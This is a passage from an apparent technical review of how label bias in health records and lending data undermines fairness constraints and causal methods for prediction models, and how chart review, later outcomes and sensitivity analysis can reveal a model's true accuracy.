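Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity also fails to recover the best classifier. This appears to be a mistake when the bias comes from missed diagnoses. They assume that the best classifier flags equal shares of both groups, and changing the labels does not change whom it flags. It therefore still satisfies demographic parity on the biased data, and the same inequality is enough to recover it.

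The results depend on several other conditions that health records often violate.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Both groups have the same true base rate | Living conditions make type 2 diabetes more common among Black patients |
| Doctors miss cases at random within the group | The missed women in Edinburgh had lower troponin levels |
| The other group's diagnoses are correct | The standard troponin test also missed heart attacks in men |
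| Doctors miss cases but do not diagnose healthy people | Clinicians may diagnose schizophrenia too often in Black patients |
| The best classifier is wrong equally often for every kind of patient | Some patients' outcomes are much harder to predict than others' |
| The amount of data is unlimited | Rare diseases provide few cases |

The condition on the best classifier's errors is especially unrealistic for rare diseases. In this model, the base rate cannot be lower than η. If 1 percent of patients have a heart attack, η is at most 1 percent, so at least 99 percent of any patients the best classifier flags would have one, a far higher share than any real risk model achieves.

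For random overdiagnosis, the corresponding constraint would be equal false positive rates. If doctors wrongly diagnose some healthy patients at random, the remaining healthy patients are still representative of all healthy patients, so the false positive rate calculated from recorded diagnoses is correct.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal-opportunity result to any distribution of data, provided that the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity and meets a robustness condition. This removes some of the simplifying assumptions, but a developer with only biased labels still cannot check whether the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity.

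Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the equalized-odds result on simulated data. They removed some of the minority group's positive cases, trained a logistic regression with seven parameters, and compared its decisions with those of the best classifier. Agreement averaged 84 percent with 300 training examples, 94 percent with 3,000 and 98 percent with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better than one constrained to equalized odds unless more than about 20 percent of the minority's positive cases were missing.

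About half of the simulated people had the positive outcome. If only 1 percent of patients had it, 30,000 patients would include about 300 cases, and a clinical model has hundreds of inputs, so it might need more data. But Akpinar and colleagues also reversed 40 percent of the labels at random, and a less noisy problem might need less data.

Unequal base rates caused a more serious failure. When the positive outcome occurred in 80 percent of the majority and 50 percent of the minority, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 42 percent of minority cases. It also did worse as the minority's rate of wrong labels moved away from the majority's rate, which was 40 percent. Akpinar and colleagues tested equalized odds, so their findings do not contradict Blum and Stangl's result for equal opportunity.

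Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, measured accuracy in a simulated fair world where the sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome. They trained credit models on biased data with increasingly strong demographic parity penalties. As the penalty grew, AUROC fell on biased test data and rose on test data from the fair world.

They then tried to construct the fair world from real data. One of their methods replaces each value that the sensitive attribute may have affected with the value at the same rank in the other group. On 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, models trained and tested on the transformed data had AUROCs of 0.712 and 0.713, compared with 0.716 on the original data. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because nobody knows which applications lenders would have approved in a fair world, and the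 AUROC measures agreement with outcomes that the method altered.

Leininger and colleagues also assumed that the causal diagram was correct and that every effect of the sensitive attribute on the outcome was unjust. The second assumption would not suit a disease such as diabetes.

### Whether causal methods avoid the problem

Causal methods also learn from recorded outcomes, but they let a developer model biased diagnosis as a causal path and block it. If clinicians diagnose schizophrenia more readily in Black patients than in white patients with the same record, the difference appears as a direct effect of race. Kashyap and colleagues therefore focused mainly on removing this effect for schizophrenia. One feature-selection method eliminated it with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.759 for the baseline model. Both figures measure agreement with the recorded diagnoses, so they don't show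 whether the model became better at identifying schizophrenia.

Blocking the path may also make accurate predictions worse. Suppose men and women with the same records have a true risk of 10 percent, but doctors diagnose 10 percent of the men and 7 percent of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, removing this direct effect of 3 percentage points while adding the least squared error gives everyone a predicted risk of 8.5 percent. This brings the women's predictions closer to their true risk but makes the men's too low.

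A developer could instead raise the women's predictions to 10 percent, but this assumes that the men's diagnoses are the correct ones. If women's true risk were 7 percent, the record would look the same, and the adjustment would introduce an error.

Some diagnostic bias acts through recorded symptoms, as when doctors overlook heart attacks without chest pain. Removing the indirect effect of sex through symptoms can keep a model from giving women lower scores because of their symptoms, but the overlooked patients are still mislabeled, so the model cannot learn to recognize them.

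The result also depends on the causal diagram. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares an expert's diagram for heart failure data with diagrams that algorithms inferred from the same data, and calculates causal effects separately for each. A similar comparison would show developers whether their choice of paths to block depends on one uncertain arrow. It would not reveal biased labels, because every diagram uses the same recorded outcomes.

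### Data that would reveal true accuracy

To measure true accuracy, researchers need outcomes that do not depend on the original diagnosis. One option is to have doctors review patients' charts. In Lee and colleagues' study, two physicians independently reviewed each patient with a raised level on the sensitive test, and a third settled disagreements. The physicians reached a diagnosis for 88 percent of these patients.

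The review must include patients without a diagnosis, because checking only recorded cases can reveal overdiagnosis but not missed disease. In the worked example, researchers could begin with the women whom the model flagged but doctors had not diagnosed. This group would contain 64 women, 24 of them ill, if the omissions were random, but 46 women, only 6 of them ill, if the model had learned to repeat the omissions. They would also need a sample of unflagged women, which would have to be large because few of those women are ill.

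Chart review cannot recover the result of a test that nobody ordered or a symptom that nobody wrote down. Shah and colleagues reduced this problem by running the sensitive test on every patient with a suspected heart attack, whatever the standard test showed. But they could not count women whose symptoms had not led anyone to suspect a heart attack.

A second clinician diagnosing schizophrenia may make the same mistake as the first. Because structured interviews have not clearly narrowed the racial gap in diagnoses, agreement between clinicians would not be enough to show that a diagnosis is correct. Researchers could have several clinicians assess patients without knowing the original diagnosis, then follow the patients for some years to see whether the diagnosis holds.

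Later outcomes can also be used to check for label bias. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) compared a model's predictions of a normal X-ray with patients' deaths and lengths of hospital stay. The comparison can expose this bias if patients with the same true chance of a normal X-ray have the same outcomes in every group. If one group receives worse treatment, more of its patients may die at the same level of disease, which would make the comparison misleading.

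Some developers can predict an objective outcome from the start. In *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues (2024) predicted death within five years of bladder removal in 16,481 patients. They advise against equalized odds and related criteria when the outcome may be biased, but consider equalized odds suitable for predicting survival.

One study divided the lowest group error rate by the highest, so 1 would mean equality. Its best method raised this ratio from 0.619 to 0.750, while accuracy went from 76.5 to 76.6 percent. Predicting death for everyone would have been about 75 percent accurate, so the model had little accuracy to lose. Unequal treatment can also affect who survives, even when deaths are recorded correctly.

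When developers have no better outcome data, they can calculate how much label bias it would take to change their conclusions. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) applies this sensitivity analysis to several types of bias. The model in the worked example, with the same true error rates for both sexes, would show a gap of 1.3 percentage points in recorded false positive rates if diagnoses were omitted at random at the rates in the ten Scottish hospitals, and 3.1 points at the Edinburgh rates. A developer who found a gap of that size would need better diagnoses before deciding whether to change the model.
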